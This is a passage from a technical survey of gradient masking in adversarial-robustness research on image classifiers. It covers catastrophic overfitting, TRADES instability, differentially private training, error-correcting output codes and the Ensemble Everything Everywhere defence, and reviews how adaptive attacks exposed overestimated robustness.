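| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Adversarial examples made on Inception v4, a different network, fooled the adversarially trained model more often than an attack on its own gradient did, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. Kurakin and colleagues had expected some protection from black-box attacks because iterative examples transfer poorly, but one-step examples transfer better and were enough to fool the model.

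The attack in the third row moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction and then takes a gradient step from there. It needs only one gradient, but it beat the attack with two gradient steps on the adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. Training on the randomised attack did little to fix this. A network trained this way on MNIST had over 90% accuracy under the randomised attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

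Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training can't weaken these examples by changing the network's own loss surface. With three such fixed networks, the highest error rate across 20 transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. The one-step attack on the network's own gradient now produced a 43.3% error rate and reached 18% of the maximum loss, nearly as much as on an ordinary network. Much of the masking was gone, but iterative attacks with full access still fooled the network about as often as before. Ensemble adversarial training therefore helped mainly against attackers who have to transfer their examples from another network.

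### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to one-step training in *Fast is better than free* (2020), starting FGSM from a random point within the limit. They found that this method could work, but starting at the original image, taking too large a step or using an unsuitable training schedule could cause "catastrophic overfitting". Accuracy under PGD then drops abruptly to 0%, even on the training images. They proposed measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses.

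The random start only partly solved the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), Jia and colleagues found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that it also fails at larger ε. They think it helps because it makes the change to the image smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. Without a random start or early stopping, their FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD (PGD-10).

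*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start lets a network recover after a collapse. In its test, FGSM training without a random start collapsed repeatedly, but a few batches of PGD training restored the network's robustness each time.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with frequent checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. A weak iterative attack would not have revealed the collapse, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose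 to 86%.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. These end points closely match Tramèr and colleagues' two solutions. The training loss barely differs between them, so minimizing it does almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust one.

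Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss near the points that the training attack reached, but adversarial examples remained closer to the image. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in 2016, when training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that value. They drew ε at random for each image instead.

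*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. It distinguishes this collapse from ordinary robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually. The finding doesn't explain why the training loss permits the shared features to disappear.

### Early warnings and remedies for the collapse

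Some measurements change before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples appear first, whose loss is lower than that of the original image. Its remedy adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages them. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient before and after the attack's step δ from a random start x′:

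```
PertAlign = cos( ∇CE(x′, y), ∇CE(x′ + δ, y) )
```

PertAlign is 1 if the loss is exactly linear and falls as the loss becomes more curved. Measuring it adds almost no computation, since one-step training already computes both gradients it uses, the first for the attack and the second while updating the weights. In one run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

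Their training method, SORA, gives every pixel its own random step size, up to a maximum that it recalculates after each batch:

```
α* = min( α_max, α_0 / (1 − v) )
```

Here v is a running average of how well the gradients before and after each step agree. When v is close to 1, the surface is nearly linear and long steps are safe. As v falls, the steps become shorter and are less likely to jump over a peak in the loss.

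Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also pulls the logits of clean and attacked images together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with the resets, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM training and 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes another method, which adapts the norm that shapes the attack's step and requires 2% more computation than FGSM training. With a noisy start and an extra consistency term, it reached 49.62%.

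The resets are sensitive to their threshold. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, one run ended at 7.94%. The resets also fail on plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually collapses too. Pan notes that four successful runs are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One run lost its robustness on the test images while PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high, so the trigger can miss a collapse.

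### TRADES

Masking can also develop when training uses a ten-step attack. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises

```
CE(x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)
```

where p(x) is the network's set of probabilities for the image x. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly, and the second penalises changes in its output under attack. A larger β puts more weight on robustness. The attack never uses the label, since it only tries to move the output away from the output on the clean image. Like adversarial logit pairing, TRADES pulls the outputs for an image and its attacked copy together.

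Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 many times with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs on CIFAR-100 looked more robust than the others under PGD-10 but did much worse under AutoAttack. These are two runs with β = 3 and ε = 8/255:

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
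|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

On the unstable run, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat PGD-10 by about 17 points, another of the 2018 warning signs. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1:

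| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The instability depends strongly on the settings, including the dataset. With batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed it at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Cutting the learning rate during training didn't help at β = 1 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. At β = 6, only two of 50 CIFAR-100 runs were unstable. With batches of 256, only one of 18 CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, at β = 1. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

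The usual method of choosing a final model probably adds to the overestimate. Li and colleagues, like many others, kept the model from the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Masking raises that accuracy, so if a run has some masked epochs, this method is likely to select one of them.

### FOSC, SGCS and a fix for TRADES

Plots of the loss around an image were much more jagged for the unstable runs than for the regular ones. To track this during training, Li and colleagues used two indicators from earlier work. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures whether an attack has converged. For an attacked image x_k after k steps, it is

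```
FOSC(x_k) = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (x + δ − x_k) · ∇CE(x_k)
          = ε ‖∇CE(x_k)‖₁ − (x_k − x) · ∇CE(x_k)
```

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit if it were linear from x_k onwards. A high value means the attack stopped at a poor point. For an image with one pixel, ε = 0.1 and a gradient of 2 at x_k, FOSC is 0 if the attack has already raised the pixel by 0.1. If the attack has lowered the pixel by 0.1, FOSC is 0.4, because the gradient at x_k points the other way.

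Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) measures whether the gradient keeps its direction during the attack:

```
SGCS = average over all pairs of steps i ≠ j of   cos( sign ∇CE(x_i), sign ∇CE(x_j) )
```

SGCS is 1 if every step has the same signs, and lower if the attack keeps changing direction. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply and SGCS fell in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 changed only slightly. FOSC would not detect every kind of masking, because its formula also gives zero when the gradient is zero. A network with a fully saturated softmax would therefore get a perfect score.

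Li and colleagues traced the instability to the KL term. Its gradient with respect to the weights spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images better than clean ones, much as in label leaking, although the attack used no labels. The best evidence is that replacing the attack in TRADES with ordinary PGD, which raises the cross-entropy of the true label, almost eliminated the instability. The network then had 19.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on clean images fell from about 53% to 50%.

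Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an epoch in which accuracy on clean training images dipped. The proposed fix imitates this. After each epoch, it measures FOSC on the validation images, and if the value exceeds a threshold, it adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also excludes epochs with a high FOSC when choosing the final model. The table gives averages for CIFAR-100 at β = 3, and the fixed runs use the same seeds as the unstable ones:

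| Runs | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Fixed | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The fix lowered accuracy under PGD-10 and raised it under AutoAttack, as expected if it removed masking. Adversarial weight perturbation, an established method for flattening the loss surface, had the opposite effect. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with it, compared with seven without.

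### Differentially private training

Training methods that have nothing to do with adversarial examples can mask gradients too. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

```
Pr[ M(D) in S ] ≤ e^b · Pr[ M(D′) in S ] + d
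```

where b is the privacy budget and d is a small allowance for failure. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes how training computes each update from a batch of B examples:

```
clip:       g_i ← g_i · min( 1, C / ‖g_i‖ )
add noise:  g = ( Σ_i g_i + N(0, σ²C²) ) / B
```

Here g_i is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the weights. Clipping shortens only gradients longer than C, unlike the normalisation that made text classifiers overconfident. The noise then hides each example's remaining influence. The noise also grows with C. With C = 10 and σ = 2, the noise on a single weight has a standard deviation of 20, while one example's entire clipped gradient has a length of at most 10.

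Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, followed up on a report by Tursynbek and colleagues that some of these settings also make networks more robust. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, one based on LeNet and one of custom design. On the custom network with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the success rate of PGD at ε = 0.3 levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. Tursynbek and colleagues had interpreted this kind of plateau as robustness.

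Other attacks gave the opposite result. For the custom network, the table shows how often the label-only Boundary Attack succeeded within an L2 distance of 1, and the L2 change with which Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the network on every image:

| Training | Boundary Attack success | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| C = 10, no noise | 17.0% | 1.38 |
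| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| C = 10, σ = 2 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| C = 10, σ = 3 | 93.6% | 0.50 |

The networks that resisted PGD were among the easiest to fool with the Boundary Attack. Neither clipping at C = 10 without noise nor adding noise with C = 1 caused this. Transfer attacks gave a consistent result, as the networks on which PGD had plateaued were the most vulnerable to adversarial examples from other models. These examples also transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than the other way round.

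Private training made some gradients vanish and others explode. At one layer of the custom network, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from −200 to 200 after private training, and a larger share of them were exactly zero. Boenisch and colleagues then trained three custom networks with settings chosen to produce masking: σ = 2 and C = 5, 6 or 7. Most of these networks' gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large. PGD plateaued on all three, but the Boundary Attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images within a distance of 1.

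Carlini and Wagner's attack uses logits and avoids the softmax, but it also struggled with these three networks because a loss on the logits can't restore a signal that is lost deeper in the network. It fooled each network on every image, but the reported changes were 1.34, 1.64 and 1.82, all larger than for the ordinary network. Some of its images for the third network were completely black. Erasing a whole digit takes a much larger change than 1.82, so the reported figures must be averages, and the attack must have missed many closer adversarial examples that the Boundary Attack found.

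On LeNet, PGD never reached a plateau. With C = 10 and σ = 3, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of 0.15, compared with 1.21 after ordinary training. These settings therefore made LeNet less robust, without the gradient masking that hid this effect in the custom network. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private training generally makes networks less robust. Their results support this for large values of C combined with noise, but less clearly for C = 1, where Carlini and Wagner's attack needed slightly smaller changes than after ordinary training on LeNet and slightly larger ones on the custom network.

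## Output codes and ensemble voting in place of one softmax

The classifiers in the earlier cases compute one logit per class, so an attacker who can't use the softmax can use the margin between two logits instead. Some defences remove that option by spreading each class over many outputs, or by combining the votes of many classifiers, and then decoding the result into one prediction. An attack needs a loss that fits the decoding step, and several of these defences looked robust because evaluators kept the old loss.

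### Class codewords

Error-correcting output codes assign each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and the classifier is trained with one output for each bit. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced them in the 1990s to improve ordinary classification. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposed them as a defense against adversarial examples.

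For example, suppose a classifier has four classes and seven outputs:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | + + + + + + + |
| Dog | − − − − + + + |
| Car | − − + + − − + |
| Ship | − + − + − + − |

Each output learns a different way to split the classes into two groups. The fifth output, for example, separates cats and dogs from cars and ships. Any two of these codewords differ in four places, so the code has a Hamming distance of 4. Ordinary "one-hot" labels, which have a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, have a distance of 2.

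To decode the outputs, the classifier squeezes each logit z_i into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function, then measures how similar the result is to each class's codeword C_k:

```
σ_i = tanh(z_i)
s_k = Σ_i C_k,i · σ_i                       similarity to class k's codeword
p_k = max(s_k, 0) / Σ_j max(s_j, 0)
```

Suppose that a photograph of a cat gives 0.9 for every bit, and an attacker flips bits towards the codeword for dog, starting from the left:

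| Bits flipped | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Cat, 100% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cat, 62.5% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −0.9 | Three-way tie |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Dog, 62.5% |
| 4 | −0.9 | 6.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Dog, 100% |

One wrong bit doesn't change the prediction. In general, a code with Hamming distance d tolerates (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down.

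Verma and Swami argue that this distance carries over to the image. Let J be the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the pixels. For small changes,

```
‖change in z‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖change in x‖        (approximately)
```

They report that ‖J‖ is about as large for output codes as for ordinary networks. If so, an attacker who has to move the logits farther also has to change the image more. But this protection requires the bits to respond to different features of the image. If one change to the pixels flips four bits at once, ‖J‖ grows along with the distance and cancels the gain. To make the bits more independent, they trained several separate networks. For a 16-bit code, four networks produce four bits each.

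They also expected adversarial examples to get low confidence. A softmax is uncertain only where the largest logits are nearly equal, whereas the similarity decoder's probabilities change more gradually, as in the table.

### The claimed robustness

Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 for PGD:

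| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% |
| One-hot labels, separate networks | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% |
| 32-bit code, separate networks | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% |

Used alone, neither a longer code nor separate networks helped much against PGD, but together they appeared to beat adversarial training with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

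The defence's creators considered gradient masking unlikely because the networks had standard components and their plot showed accuracy dropping rapidly as ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, increased. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defence still had nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, but an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square at that limit, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right under a competent attack.

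### Where the decoder loses the gradient

The gradient of a loss L with respect to the image passes through every tanh:

```
∇L = Σ_i (∂L/∂σ_i) · (1 − σ_i²) · ∇z_i
```

The middle factor is the slope of the tanh. It is 0.42 when the bit's logit is 1, about 0.01 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. At 10, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the tanh to exactly 1 and the slope to zero. A classifier with high confidence in every bit therefore returns almost no gradient, much like a saturated softmax.

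Tramèr and colleagues found further problems in the published code. It took the logarithm of the decoded result and passed it through a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy then took another logarithm. The softmax would undo the first logarithm in exact arithmetic, but they judged the sequence exceptionally unstable with rounding.

The decoder can be flat even without rounding. In the first row of the cat example, the three wrong classes have negative similarities, which the decoder sets to zero. The confidence in "cat" is therefore exactly 100% and stays there under any small change, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero.

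These steps do not always stop PGD, which reduced the accuracy of the single network with a 16-bit code to 9.9% through the same kind of decoder. The amount of masking probably depends on how far training pushes the bits' logits from zero.

### Attacking the bits directly

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid function and the logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with the margin loss. With bits written as +1 and −1, this amounts to

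```
r_k  = Σ_i C_k,i · z_i
loss = max_{j≠y} r_j − r_y
```

For a given wrong class j, the gradient is twice the sum of the gradients of the bits in which the two codewords differ, each with its sign set by j's codeword. As with the ordinary margin loss, high confidence doesn't shrink it. A single very large logit can dominate the sum, so the ranking by r_k can differ from the real decoder's ranking. The attacker therefore has to check each result on the original model.

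This attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 20% at ε = 0.031. Three additions brought it below 5%: running the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, repeating each run from five random starts, and counting a success at any step instead of only the last one.

### A loss that matches the defence

The same work broke twelve other defences. Most of the thirteen original papers had already included adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues blame many of those attacks' failures on inconsistent losses. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Even perfectly maximising an inconsistent loss can produce an image that the classifier gets right. This problem is separate from masking, which makes the maximum hard to find.

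"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" recommends starting with the simplest loss that describes the whole defence and adding terms only if attacks using that loss fail. If the defence has many components, attacking one or two may be enough. Targeted attacks are sometimes easier to formulate than untargeted ones, and a score-based or label-only attack may work when the loss is hard to differentiate. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences in the paper, so evaluators can't automate the process of adapting attacks to each defence.

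Two of the other defences were ensembles, and neither needed an unusual loss to break. One trained several networks with a penalty that encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its paper reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, but the attacks it used ran for only ten steps and hadn't converged. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. It fell to 0% with repeated runs and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original.

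The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since an attacker needs only two of the three votes, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original paper had reported 13.5% accuracy at the much larger limit of 0.1.

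### A bit-by-bit targeted attack

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, attempted the harder task of making the classifier output a randomly chosen class. They first adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack by replacing the class logits with the codeword similarities s_k. This loss is consistent with the decoder, but it still passes through the tanh and changes little when the image changes.

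Their own attack uses the bits' logits. For a target codeword with bits t_i, it solves

```
minimise   ‖δ‖ − λ · min( min_i 2 t_i z_i(x + δ), c )
```

The inner minimum selects the bit that disagrees most with the target codeword, so the attack adjusts that bit until another becomes the worst. It stops pushing the bits toward the codeword once they all agree with it by the margin c. This is stricter than decoding requires, since a few wrong bits would still give the target class.

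Each classifier had one network branch per bit, and the branches shared the first six layers. The attacks used 300 images from each dataset, and the table shows how often the strongest attack settings reached the target class. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and these experiments used 32 classes with 32-bit codewords.

| Data | Output code, adapted Carlini–Wagner | Output code, bit-by-bit | Ordinary network, Carlini–Wagner |
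|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 42.3% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | 57.6% | 72.3% | 78.0% |

On traffic signs, changing only the loss shifted the success rate by 51 percentage points. An evaluator who ran only the adapted attack would have concluded that the longer codewords gave substantial protection.

These success rates are for targeted attacks with no fixed limit on the change, so they don't translate into robust accuracy. The size of the changes suggests a modest benefit. The distortion figures correspond to a typical change of about 3.1 brightness steps per pixel on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary network. The figures are 2.9 and 1.9 on traffic signs, and 19 and 14 on MNIST. The ordinary network faced a different attack, so part of the difference may come from the attacks.

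Raising c also removed the expected low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the attacker's class an average probability of 0.546 with c = 0 and 0.993 with c = 5. The latter is higher than the 0.908 it gave the true class of unaltered images. The success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, partly because Zhang and colleagues excluded images that did not reach the margin.

### Black-box attacks on output codes

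If the decoder only hides gradients, an attacker who never uses them should do about as well against output codes as against an ordinary network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this on nine defences with Papernot and colleagues' substitute-network attack. They gave the attacker 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data.

On CIFAR-10, the output code was less accurate under attack than an undefended network at every level of attacker data except 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more accurate than the undefended network by an average of 6.82 percentage points. Mahmood and colleagues regard any gain below 25 points as marginal, and seven of the nine defences gained less than that against the attacker with all the data. They left out attacks that search by querying the model directly, because small amounts of randomness can defeat such attacks.

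### Fully independent networks

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) suspected that earlier output codes failed because groups of bits shared most of their layers. They trained a separate network for every bit and compared these with networks in which two or four bits shared their early layers. The PGD attacks were limited to ε = 0.031, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had an L2 limit of 1 and bypassed the tanh. These are their CIFAR-10 results for 16-bit codes.

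| Bits per shared network | Unaltered images | PGD, last step only | PGD, success at any step | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 85.8% | 41.1% | 26.4% | 27.0% |

The accuracy of an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks fell to almost 0%, so having many networks doesn't by itself explain the remaining accuracy. With shared layers, attacks usually flipped eight bits, the full distance to another codeword. With independent networks, they more often flipped only about four, just enough to change the prediction. This supports the view that Verma and Swami's argument depends on how independently the bits respond to a change in the image.

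The number of correctable errors mattered less. A 64-bit code tolerates 15 wrong bits and a 16-bit code only three. With independent networks, however, the 64-bit version did worse, at 23.6% under its strongest PGD attack and 16.3% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Philippon and Gagné think the shorter code's bits had more distinct tasks.

Bypassing the tanh made no difference to PGD on the independent networks, so this version seems to mask gradients much less. The hinge loss used in training, max(1 − C_y,i z_i, 0), may explain why. It stops pushing a bit's logit once it reaches 1 on the correct side, where the tanh still has a slope of 0.42.

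Even so, the 26.4% is probably too high. PGD often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, which explains the 15-point difference between the last two PGD columns and suggests an uneven loss surface. All the attacks were untargeted, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed targeted runs and restarts to lower accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%. Philippon and Gagné note, as evidence against masking, that accuracy fell to about 0% at ε = 0.08. This rules out severe masking but not moderate masking at ε = 0.031.

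Output codes can also be combined with adversarial training. When each network trained on examples that fooled its own bit, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.2% and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 75.2%. When all the networks trained on examples that fooled the whole ensemble, accuracy under PGD was 36.4%. An attack on the ensemble needs to fool only some of the bits, so the other networks learn little from it.

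### Learned codewords and high-dimensional labels

Later work changed the codewords. Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, trained all the bits' networks together and reported up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. This improvement is hard to interpret because it was measured with well-known white-box attacks, and the accuracy of Verma and Swami's method came largely from masked gradients.

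High-dimensional or multi-way label encodings give each class a target vector of real numbers instead of bits. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, works this way. It trains a network g to place each image near a fixed centre μ_y for its class and predicts the class with the nearest centre. Its evaluation relied on standard attacks such as PGD on the cross-entropy, with the negative distances to the centres as logits.

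Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A lead of 200 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but dividing the logits by a constant, as against defensive distillation, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre in turn:

```
minimise   ‖g(x + δ) − μ_j‖²
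```

This left under 0.5% accuracy at ε = 0.031, so the encoding offered essentially no protection.

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) lets the network learn its own codewords. Contrastive training produces the initial codewords by pulling together the outputs for two altered copies of the same image and pushing apart those for different images. The paper reports tests of three variants against FGSM and PGD, but doesn't state the size of the permitted change or the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the variant with the best accuracy on unaltered images had 40.77% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.21% under PGD. The best accuracy under PGD was 14.51%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

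According to Chou and Chen's formula, the decoder applies a softmax to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, this limits confidence to about 45%, so softmax saturation isn't masking the gradient. But Chou and Chen ran no attack designed for the codewords, and the 14.51% can't be compared with results for other defences without the attack settings.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) uses the redundancy of a Hadamard code to detect attacks. The attack by Zhang and colleagues is a natural test for such a detector because it can make every bit match the wrong class's codeword.

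### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. It collects its votes from inside a single network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a different team from the one behind the bit-by-bit attack, describe three parts:

1. The defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random noise, enlarges each copy to the original size and adds noise again. The network receives all the copies together. The code also applies random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
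2. A small linear classifier at each of several layers turns that layer's features into a full set of logits.
3. A function called CrossMax combines the layers' logits.

CrossMax arranges the logits in a table with one row per layer and one column per class. It subtracts the largest value in each row, then the largest value in each column, and gives each class its k-th highest remaining score. The released code uses k = 3. Here is a smaller example with three layers and k = 2, in which an attacker has strongly affected the third layer:

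| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 8.3 | | |
| Second highest | | | 0 | −1 |

The mean would give "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat" because one extreme layer can't outweigh the other two. This also limits the gradient. The score for "cat" is a logit minus itself, which is always zero, and the score for "dog" depends only on layer 2. A gradient attack therefore gets no information about layers 1 and 3 until the order of the scores changes.

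Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They evaluated the model with AutoAttack, and also showed that unbounded attacks on it produced images with recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on earlier robust models had.

### Plotting the loss surface

Zhang and colleagues applied two existing tests and found strong signs of masking. The first was a plot of the loss around an image x. To draw one, an evaluator chooses a direction d_1 that leads to a known adversarial example and a random direction d_2 at right angles to it, then computes

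```
L( x + α d_1 + β d_2 )
```

for a grid of values of α and β and plots the loss as a height. If the surface rises steadily towards the adversarial example, following the gradient should work. A flat area around the image points to a vanishing gradient, and many separate peaks point to local maxima like those found after logit squeezing.

The plot of the loss surface for this defence had many sharp spikes. When Zhang and colleagues used the same random noise for every point, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over many random draws also showed a more stable overall shape, with small spikes left. Most of the roughness therefore came from the randomness, not the network.

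Such a plot covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, so a smooth plot doesn't show that gradients are useful everywhere. Making the plot also requires an adversarial example, which an evaluator may not have if every attack fails.

The second test, by Zimmermann and colleagues, checks whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The evaluator replaces and retrains the network's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the limit. A sound attack should then succeed on every image, but the defence's original attack succeeded on only 60%.

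### The attack without CrossMax

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at ε = 8/255. Their main change was to replace CrossMax with a simple mean, attack that version and transfer the results to the real model. Each of the four PGD rows adds a step to the one before:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
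| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version with a mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss and more averaging and steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The transfer step also shows that CrossMax made adversarial images harder for the attack to find, rather than making the classifier robust to them. The model was easier to attack when a mean replaced CrossMax, and the adversarial images found that way also fooled the model with CrossMax. The APGD version, which Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had developed separately, began with a perturbation limit of 3ε and tightened it to ε during the run.

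The remaining 11% to 14% may include some real robustness, since PGD usually reduces an undefended network to about zero. The estimate is rough because it comes from 100 images and a noisy classifier, and a better attack could lower it.

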